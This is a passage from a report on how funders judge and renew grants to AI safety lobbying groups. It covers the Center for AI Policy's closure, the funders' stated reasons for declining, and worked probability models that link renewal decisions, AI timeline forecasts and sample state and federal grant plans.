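Green-Lowe estimated that this would cost a funder the size of Open Philanthropy about $600,000 a year, roughly half a percent of what he said it spent on AI governance. He also thought the funders' staffing made the problem worse. At five large funders, he counted four people with a research background for every one with political experience, and found almost nobody who had made grants outside effective altruism, the movement most of these funders come from.

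One grantmaker replied that groups would game a published target, for example by scheduling hundreds of meetings with junior staff who had no influence. Green-Lowe responded by proposing to score the quality of meetings as well. A funder could also agree beforehand on outcomes that are harder to inflate, such as winning over a former opponent.

A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested measuring every project in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but later told Green-Lowe that such estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on their best judgement. Green-Lowe thought a rough number was still better than none. This seems right for comparing very different projects, but any figure for a single lobbying group would depend almost entirely on guesses about how likely a law was to pass and how much it would help.

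His claim that funders used no formal criteria was a little too strong, since Open Philanthropy had published criteria and two other funds used numerical scores. He had better support for his complaint that none of the funders told an advocacy group in advance what results would earn a renewal, or explained afterwards how it had fallen short.

### Why the funders said no

Some of the reasons people give for the refusals come from the funders' replies to Green-Lowe, while others are guesses by people who weren't involved in the decisions.

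| Reason | Who gave it |
| --- | --- |
| Money for lobbying groups is scarce, so the bar is especially high | Open Philanthropy, in its rejection |
| Doubts about the group's political skill, and a lobbying record that was not strong enough | Open Philanthropy, in its rejection |
| Better opportunities in AI policy than donors could fund | Longview, and one evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
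| Advice from people in Washington | Another evaluator for the same fund |
| Fear that the group would soften its message to gain influence | One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, in conversation |
| Hiring too fast, and disagreements within the team | The former employee, after talking to people who knew the funders |
| Fear that advocacy would backfire or turn AI safety partisan | The former employee, describing what seemed to worry funders |
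| Funders' preference for the research they know | Green-Lowe |

Open Philanthropy's reply was the most specific. It praised the group's policy ideas and said it had initially underestimated the group's lobbying record. However, it thought the group was strongest at developing proposals and educating policymakers, which an ordinary charity could do. Longview said the group was doing good work and that it might recommend the group to donors later. The Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection in March 2024 and said it couldn't provide feedback.

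The risk that advocacy will backfire deserves more attention than these replies gave it. A bad research paper usually wastes only the money spent on it, but a clumsy lobbyist can alienate a congressional office for years or help pass a bad law that Congress never repeals. AI safety could also become associated with one party. One critic of Green-Lowe's essays argued that this had already begun when advocates worked with the Biden administration on its AI executive order and Republicans turned against the policies because Biden had adopted them. Green-Lowe thought this opposition was shallower than the critic claimed, and advised supporting only bills with sponsors from both parties. His group had worked with offices in both parties, so the risk of backfiring is a better argument against careless advocacy than against his group.

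Some funders reportedly also feared that a weak group would take up congressional staff time that a better one could have used. The former employee doubted this, since a staff member who gets interested in AI may be more willing to take the next meeting. Both effects are plausible, and nobody seems to have measured which is larger.

Another objection came from a reader of Green-Lowe's appeal for donations, who warned that if every large funder has passed on a group, they may know something bad about it that they would rather not say in public. That is a good reason for a small donor to be careful. But several refusals could rest on only a few opinions, because one evaluator said he was mainly deferring to people in Washington, and others may have asked the same people.

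### What the closure shows

The group existed for about two years, the length of one Congress, though its work was split between the 118th and the 119th. It had its full staff for only the last few months. The absence of a law therefore says almost nothing about its quality. Suppose a funder thinks the group is equally likely to be good or mediocre, and that a good group would give its bill a 10% chance of passing in that time and a mediocre one a 5% chance. When the bill doesn't pass, the probability that the group is good falls from 50% to

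(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 49%.

The group's closure mainly shows that donors lost confidence in it, for reasons that could have been good or bad. Interviews with congressional staff would be much more informative, especially with those in the three offices that changed their bills and those who met the group and then ignored it. Turnover in the group's first year is also relevant, because lobbying depends on long relationships. The former employee thought hiring too fast was probably the most serious mistake and had left some people in the wrong jobs, but knew of nobody who thought the group had done more harm than good.

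A group's forecasts are also evidence of its political judgement. In its appeal for 2025, the Center for AI Policy called political gridlock a "small risk" and expected Republican control of the whole federal government to make action on AI safety more likely. Congress has since passed few laws of any kind. This counts slightly against the group's judgement, although it also acknowledged in the appeal that a law might take a long time.

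The group was right that another crisis could come soon. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the government in April 2026, ten months after the group closed. But the fast response came from the president and the Commerce Department. Green-Lowe had focused on Congress, partly because a new president can cancel an executive order, so his lobbyists might have been preparing the wrong people.

Two months later, the draft of the Great American AI Act proposed compulsory outside audits and a federal body to set standards for them, much as the group's model bill had. Many others had also proposed audits, so the similarity doesn't show that the group influenced the draft. Someone could check by comparing the two texts for shared unusual wording and asking the drafters which models they used. If the drafters did use the group's bill, the money was better spent than the group's funders thought.

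### The groups that kept their funding

Other advocates kept raising money after 2025, so funders had not given up on lobbying altogether. Open Philanthropy had made large grants to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which built the biggest AI policy team of any advocacy group in Washington. That group worked on present harms as well as catastrophic risks and supported moderate bills, such as those increasing funding for the government's work on AI standards. Green-Lowe thought it was better placed than his own group to work on those bills. His group asked for binding rules that few members of Congress were ready to support.

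The Secure AI Project worked mainly at the state level. It co-sponsored California's SB 53 and worked closely with the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, both of which became law in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had already paid the project $520,000 in speculation grants, more than the $383,000 the fund's evaluators eventually recommended. A funder looking for results within a year or two could find them in this state work. But state legislatures pass a larger share of their bills than Congress does. SB 53 was also weaker than its predecessor, and the final RAISE Act was weaker than its first version. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the Secure AI Project had better lobbyists.

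If funders reward recent wins, they will tend to favour moderate requests in places where lawmakers are already sympathetic. That makes sense if small laws lead to stronger ones. But groups that prepare for an unlikely federal law would look like failures most of the time, even if such a law would be worth far more than the smaller ones. Tallinn's published priorities include liability laws, off-switches and speed limits for AI, so at least one large donor wants more than disclosure.

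Individual donors can give to lobbying groups more freely than foundations can, but they know less about the groups. In *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors*, one donor thought such gifts were generally better than gifts to charities, but found it hard to tell which groups most needed money or lobbied most effectively. Public grant lists don't help much, because funders often leave out political grants and rarely explain why they refused one.

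Since the closure, Coefficient Giving has assigned more staff to finding gaps in AI governance themselves and fewer to open applications. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, by mid-2026 it was hiring for US AI policy roles in Washington. This hiring partly answers Green-Lowe's complaint about political experience. But neither Coefficient nor the other large funders seem to have published a standard for judging a lobbying group after a defeat.

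Berger's 2026 letter describes one advocacy campaign that he considers a success. In the early and mid-2010s many academics already believed that zoning rules raised the cost of housing, but almost nobody was organising to change them. Berger, who then ran Coefficient Giving's US policy grants, made small grants to pro-housing groups in California. In October 2025 the state passed SB 79, a major housing law that the organisation counts among its biggest wins.

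This is close to Green-Lowe's argument that research needs advocates before it can change a law. But the housing campaign had about ten years to grow, and Berger writes that continued fast progress in AI now looks to him like the default. A funder who agrees has less time to wait for a law and to find out which advocates are good.

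## Setting grant length, review dates and stopping rules

A renewal rule is easier to agree on before the first grant than after a defeat, when the advocates' jobs may depend on it. The rule needs four estimates: the chance of a win in each cycle, how much a defeat should lower that chance, the chance that a law will come too late to matter, and the value of a timely law. All the inputs below are assumptions, and a funder should replace them with its own.

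### Cumulative odds

The first row uses an assumed win rate of 15% per two-year cycle, the top of the range for federal campaigns that have already failed twice. The second row uses the bottom of the range.

| Assumed win rate per cycle | Won by cycle 1 | Won by cycle 3 | Won by cycle 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 15% | 39% | 56% |
| 7% | 7% | 20% | 30% |

Even at the higher rate, a funder who pays for one cycle has a 15% chance of seeing a law pass. A funder who would quit after any defeat should therefore start only if that chance is worth the whole cost.

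### Learning from a lost cycle

A defeat should lower the funder's opinion of a campaign, but usually not by much. Assume that a new campaign is equally likely to be strong, with a 30% chance of winning in each cycle, or weak, with a 5% chance. Strong campaigns lose a cycle 70% of the time and weak ones 95% of the time, so after one loss the probability that the campaign is strong is

(0.5 × 0.70) ÷ (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 42%.

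Repeating the calculation gives the figures for further losses:

| Cycles lost | Chance that the campaign is strong | Chance of a win in the next cycle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 42% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 35% | 13.8% |
| 3 | 29% | 12.1% |
| 5 | 18% | 9.5% |

Six years of defeats lower the chance of winning the next cycle by less than a third. A funder can learn more from a good review that takes a few weeks. Suppose that 60% of strong campaigns, but only 20% of weak ones, win over a former opponent during a cycle. After one loss, the chance that a campaign is strong is 42%. That chance rises to 69% if the campaign won over an opponent and falls to 27% if it didn't, which is slightly lower than after three defeats with no other information.

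Defeats are more informative when a good campaign would probably have won. For a modest disclosure bill in a friendly state, a funder might assume that a strong campaign has a 60% chance of winning per cycle and a weak one has 20%. One loss cuts the probability that the campaign is strong from 50% to 33%, and a second cuts it to 20%. So it makes sense to be less patient with easy bills than with hard ones.

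### AI forecasts as a deadline

An AI law can pass and still come too late, for example if it bans a kind of system that companies have already released. Assume a 20% chance in each cycle that this deadline arrives, and count a win as timely only if the deadline has not arrived by the end of the cycle. With a 15% win rate, the chance of a timely win in the first cycle is 0.15 × 0.80 = 12%. To win in a later cycle, the campaign must still be trying and the deadline must still lie ahead, so each cycle's chance is 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of the one before. Added up over all future cycles, the chance of a timely win is

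0.12 ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 37.5%.

About two-thirds of that, or 26 percentage points, falls in the first three cycles. Under these assumptions, a campaign that could keep trying forever would eventually win, but probably too late.

The 20% has to come from forecasts of AI progress, and those published in 2026 differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a panel's estimates of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047.

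Some people who follow AI closely expect much faster change. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a discussion Patel hosted, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind gave about a 20% chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

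"Before 2029" covers almost exactly the 120th Congress, so Erdil's 20% matches the assumption above for the next cycle. But Erdil also gave a range of 10–20% over three years in the conversation, which would make the figure for one Congress lower. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). At that rate, the chance over a two-year Congress would be 56%.

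The rerun calculation treats each forecaster's milestone as the deadline, spreads the risk evenly over the cycles from January 2027, and keeps the win rate at 15%. The risk per cycle is about 4% for the panel's forecast and 9.4% for Erdil's median date. The short forecast uses 50%, rounded from Kokotajlo's estimate.

| Forecast | Assumed chance per cycle that the deadline arrives | Timely win in first cycle | Timely win within three cycles | Timely win ever |
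| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long: expert panel | 4% | 14.4% | 36% | 78% |
| Erdil's median date | 9.4% | 13.6% | 32% | 59% |
| Main assumption | 20% | 12.0% | 26% | 37.5% |
| Short: Kokotajlo | 50% | 7.5% | 12% | 13% |

Using the short forecast instead of the long one cuts the total chance of a timely win to a sixth, but only halves the chance in the first cycle. Forecasts therefore matter less for the next renewal than for slow investments, such as founding an organisation that will take five years to become effective. The 78% figure is also too optimistic, because it is based on a campaign win rate that never falls.

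The panel's forecast may be too slow. The experts answered in April and May, before the autumn's advances in mathematics that helped change Patel's mind. They also expected that by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability. METR, an AI evaluation group, measured 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed. But fast progress on software tasks doesn't show when AI will outperform professionals in every occupation, and Patel, as a podcast host, has reason to invite people with striking views. A funder who isn't sure whom to believe could reasonably use 20% and check whether the decision would change at 4% or 50%.

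Forecasters also change their minds during a grant. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026), Kokotajlo and a colleague, Eli Lifland, moved their dates later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. A funder should update the deadline at each scheduled review, rather than after every new forecast, so that grantees can plan.

The date by which a law must pass depends on what the law does, so none of these milestones gives it exactly. A ban on building superintelligence is useless once someone has built it, while a duty to report incidents could still help afterwards. A rule on models that can hack into computer systems may be needed years before AI can do every office job. Laws also take time to begin working. The Illinois audits, for example, start about eighteen months after the governor signed the bill. The funder should therefore set a separate deadline for each bill,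 early enough to leave time for the law to take effect.

### When another cycle is worth the money

A funder should renew a grant when the chance of a timely win in the next cycle, multiplied by the value of the law, exceeds the cost of the grant. The value of the law is the most the funder would pay for it if it were certain to pass in time. The funder can estimate this by asking what else the same money could achieve.

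Take a campaign that has lost one cycle and so has a 15.6% chance in the next. With a 20% chance that the deadline arrives, the chance of a timely win is 12.5%. If the renewal costs $1 million and the campaign would collapse without it, the law must be worth at least

$1 million ÷ 0.125 = $8 million.

But if other donors might keep the campaign going, the funder should count only the chance of a win that its grant adds. If the grant adds two percentage points, or 1.6 after allowing for the deadline, the law must be worth at least $62.5 million to justify the grant. A funder whose grant the campaign depends on should therefore renew much more readily than one whose grant other donors might replace, even when the bill and its odds of passage are the same.

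Money already spent isn't a reason to renew a grant or to end it. If the funder has put $3 million into the campaign, it can't get that money back whatever it decides. Past grants matter only through what they produced, such as an experienced lobbyist or a draft that committee staff trust, and the estimated chance of winning should already account for those.

A funder need only look one cycle ahead if the odds of winning fall after every defeat, as they do in the strong-and-weak example, because a grant that isn't worth making now will be even less worthwhile later. Looking only one cycle ahead is a mistake if the odds are likely to improve. For example, a campaign blocked by the present US president might have poor prospects in 2027–28 but much better ones after a new president takes office in January 2029, and keeping a small team together until then may be cheaper than hiring a new one.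 Since campaigners can almost always find some reason for hope, the funder should write down which event it is waiting for and when it expects that event to happen.

### Patience and speed

Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, has chosen to move quickly. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) says that its grants for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding grew from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and were still rising in 2026. It is scaling up first because transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. It also expects a wave of new donations and wants organisations to be ready to use them. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more than money in two years. Coefficient Giving recently approved one $10 million grant twelve days after the first conversation. Two of its large recent grants to research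 groups run for two and three years, so a funder can decide quickly and still give multi-year grants.

A further argument in political work is that opportunities expire. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026) points out that candidates' positions in 2026 will shape what people run on in 2028, so later money will have less effect on policy. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, adds in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that donating now creates more places to donate to one to five years from now. This is plausible for advocacy, because a group that hires its first lobbyist in 2027 can use a much larger grant in 2029.

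Funders may have reason to be patient because money could be better spent later. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note by a research group, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. With more time, a movement can grow, learn which strategies work and find projects that can absorb large sums. Forethought thinks people who can do useful work immediately should focus on the shorter scenarios, but funders trying to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most influence if full automation comes towards the end of a two-to-ten-year range. Its estimates cover AI safety as a whole, so they are only indirect evidence about lobbying.

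An older calculation, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, also recommended slower spending than one might expect. Even on a ten-year timeline, a funder in its model would spend only 5% of its remaining money each year for the first decade. About 60% would then be left, ignoring investment returns. The post calls this a toy model with many unrealistic simplifications.

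Another argument for waiting is political. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development, and according to the episode's subtitle, people still wouldn't understand what was at stake if a pause came now. If that is right, a campaign for strict limits might do better after the public has seen more of what AI can do. But this argument applies mainly to demanding proposals. A reporting law could help the public and legislators understand the risks, which is a reason to pass it early.

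The deadline model gives a rough test for choosing between spending and saving. Delaying a whole campaign by one two-year cycle multiplies its chance of a timely win by the chance that the deadline doesn't arrive during the delay. If the deadline has a 20% chance of arriving each cycle, the campaign keeps 80% of its original chance, so the saved money must become at least 25% more effective to make up for the delay. The required gain is only about 4% under the long forecast and 100% under the short one.

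Forethought says the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, or 21–56% over two years. If savings became more effective at the same pace, which is a generous assumption, waiting would be better than spending now under the long forecast, roughly equal at 20% and much worse under the short one. Whatever the forecast, a funder with no good group to support should wait, since hurried lobbying can do harm. But if a capable group already exists, most of the chance of a timely win falls in the first few cycles, so it is hard to justify holding back the group's budget to earn investment returns.

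### Keeping a proposal ready for a crisis

Funders have reason to pay for readiness whether they expect change to come quickly or slowly. Forethought thinks detailed plans based on existing techniques are most valuable if time is short. If change is slower, there are more years in which an accident or scandal could open a policy window. In 2026 the government restricted a model about two months after the Mythos announcement, which is less time than many funders take to process an application.

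Readiness can be fairly cheap. It requires an up-to-date draft, a sponsor, someone whom committee staff will call, and a version that the president or an agency could adopt without Congress. Assume that this costs $400,000 per cycle, that a crisis which opens a policy window has a 20% chance of happening in a cycle, and that preparation raises the chance of passage in a crisis from 10% to 15%. The grant then adds

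0.20 × (15 − 10) = 1 percentage point

to the chance of a win, or 0.8 points after allowing for a 20% chance that the deadline arrives. It is worth making if the law is worth at least $50 million to the funder.

Suppose that a full campaign costs $1.5 million and adds two points in total, one of them from readiness. The campaign breaks even if the law is worth about $94 million. But the $1.1 million spent beyond readiness adds only the second point, so it is worth spending only if the law is worth at least $137.5 million. A funder who values the law at $100 million should therefore pay only for readiness, even though the full campaign would pass the simple test.

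### Do longer grants produce better results?

Exponent Philanthropy's *Rethinking Annual Grants* quotes a former campaigner, Sean Dobson, whose advocacy campaigns rarely ended within one year. Many funders seem to accept this. In *Flexible, Reliable Funding* (2025), a survey by the US grantmaker network GEO, 87% of respondents reported giving at least some multi-year grants, up from 79% in 2017. Evidence that longer grants lead to more wins is harder to find.

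The Ford Foundation's BUILD programme is the most relevant large example. From 2016 it gave social justice organisations five-year grants they could spend flexibly, along with support for strengthening the organisations themselves. Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD*, report that 83% of the organisations they surveyed said BUILD had contributed to their impact "to a large extent". One of them, a coalition of Minnesota congregations called ISAIAH, used the money to hire organisers from new communities and later helped win paid family and medical leave in the state.

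However, Ford commissioned the evaluation, which relies heavily on what grantees said about their own funder. Only 110 of 289 organisations completed the survey, and the evaluation had no comparison group with shorter grants. Organisations that received a second BUILD grant were more likely to report a large contribution than those still waiting to hear about further funding (91% against 77%). But each group had about thirty organisations or fewer, so chance could explain the gap, and Ford may have renewed the organisations that were already doing best.

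The evaluation is more useful on how to end a grant. Ford's staff aimed to discuss what would follow a grant at least a year before the money ran out. But in early 2024, 56% of the organisations that had received their grants in 2019 still hadn't heard what would follow, although the grants were due to end that year. The share of all surveyed organisations whose planning suffered from the uncertainty rose from 25% in 2021 to 38% in 2024. Some didn't know whether they could hire, and one said it had never been told that renewal might not happen. A five-year grant gives less security than it seems to if the grantee spends the fifth year not knowing whether it will be renewed. Ford has since ended BUILD, though over 80% of its grants are now flexible and multi-year, according to Devex's *The Ford Foundation's BUILD initiative is over, but its influence isn't*.

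Most studies with comparison groups don't test grant length. Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, used 5,071 applications to a UK lottery fund whose grants could last up to three years. Some applicants with the same formal scores got different funding decisions, for reasons that probably had little to do with their quality. Among smaller charities, grant recipients were more likely to survive, and their income stayed higher well after the grant had probably ended. This is good evidence that a grant can keep a small organisation alive, but it doesn't show whether a three-year grant works better than three annual ones.

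Flexibility may also matter less than its supporters think. Independent Sector's *Unrestricted Grants and Their Impact on Nonprofits* reports that 18 recipients of five-year unrestricted grants increased their cash reserves from about 3.5 months of spending to 6.5. But *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?* (Walsh 2025) compares 567 recipients of unrestricted gifts from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott with similar nonprofits, and finds that the recipients attracted more donations and expanded without putting a larger share of their money into savings or overhead. If restricted grants had left them short of both, we would expect those shares to have risen. Pay for the highest-paid employee rose by 9%, which could help keep good leaders or could just be a cost. Scott's gifts were one-off payments, so these results concern the flexibility and size of grants more than their duration.

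The closest test of patient funding comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute's scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and explored more new subjects. According to MIT News, the study compared 73 of the institute's scientists with two groups of NIH grantees, one of 393 and one of 92. The NIH grants already lasted three to five years but had narrower aims and stopped at once if not renewed, so grant length alone can't explain the difference. According to Nintil, a blog on science and technology, the effect is suspiciously large and probably wouldn't extend beyond elite scientists. Unlike biologists, lobbyists also usually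 face an opponent who is trying to make their project fail.

No study in this report compares similar policy campaigns on long and short grants. The best reason for a grant to cover a whole legislative cycle is that a shorter one ends before anyone can know the result. The case for committing beyond one cycle is weaker and depends on whether the group would otherwise lose good staff.

### Sample plans for a state bill and a federal bill

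The state plan is for a bill that would add compulsory annual audits to California's frontier AI law. California has already rejected such audits twice, in the 2024 veto and the 2025 amendments. The federal plan is for the invented bill from the earlier example, which would require AI developers to report serious incidents and has lapsed once. All the sums and probabilities are assumptions.

| | California audit bill | Federal incident-reporting bill |
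| --- | --- | --- |
| Full win | Independent audits every year | Reports to a federal agency within 72 hours |
| Partial win | Audits every two years | Reports within 15 days |
| Chance of a win in this cycle, with and without the grant | 20% and 12% | 7% and 5% |
| Grant | $600,000, January 2027 to March 2029 | $1.5 million, January 2027 to July 2029 |
| First review | February 2028, after the deadline for passing the first chamber | December 2027, halfway through the Congress |
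| Evidence due | The vote count, and the governor's objections in the words of the governor's staff | A sponsor on the right committee, a former opponent's terms for accepting the bill, and a larger bill that could carry it |
| Second review | October 2028, after the governor's deadline for signing bills | Interviews in October 2028, then a decision by the end of January 2029 |
| Evidence due | The result, and interviews with staff and opponents about what the group changed | What committee staff say about the group, and the positions of the new president and committee chairs |
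| Grounds for exit | Congress overrides state audit rules, no legislator will refile the bill, or the governor rejects any audit duty | Another law already requires the reports, no majority-party member will sponsor the bill, or two reviews in a row find no movement among those blocking it |
| Closing grant | $80,000 for six months | $175,000 for six months |

Each grant outlasts its legislative cycle by several months, so the funder can see the result and still give notice. With the closing grant, each group has about a year between the decision to stop and the end of its funding, which is the notice Ford's staff aimed for. The closing grants pay about 60% of the previous monthly rate, close to what MacArthur paid when it left nuclear security. They should cover handing drafts and contacts to other groups and, after a win, commenting on the detailed rules.

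With a 20% chance that the deadline arrives during the cycle, the California grant adds 6.4 percentage points to the chance of a timely win, and the federal grant adds 1.6. To justify the grants, the California law has to be worth at least $9.4 million to the funder and the federal law at least $94 million. A federal law might well be worth ten times as much, because it would cover the whole country and be harder for companies to avoid, but a funder relying on that judgment should write down its reasons.

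Replacing the long forecast with the short one roughly doubles both thresholds, from about $8 million and $78 million to $15 million and $150 million. A mistake about how much the grant adds could easily matter more. If the federal grant added half a point instead of two, its threshold at 20% would rise to $375 million. The group's contribution therefore deserves more of the review than AI forecasts do.

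Under either plan, a lapse alone is not a reason to stop funding. If the federal bill lapses again and the new president opposes any duties on developers, the funder could reduce the grant to the $400,000 readiness budget until the political situation changes. If the interviews show that the proposal has support but the group doesn't, the funder could move the money to another group with the same goal. The California funder should examine a second grant more closely after a loss, because state campaigns have won more often and the governor's objection will be easier to identify.

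Some events should trigger a review within two weeks, even if none is scheduled. Examples are a serious AI accident, a sudden offer to put the proposal into a larger bill, and a vote in Congress on overriding state laws. The funder could keep $200,000 outside the main grants for such events and let one person release it. Otherwise, advocates who have a bill and a sponsor ready may spend the policy window applying for money.
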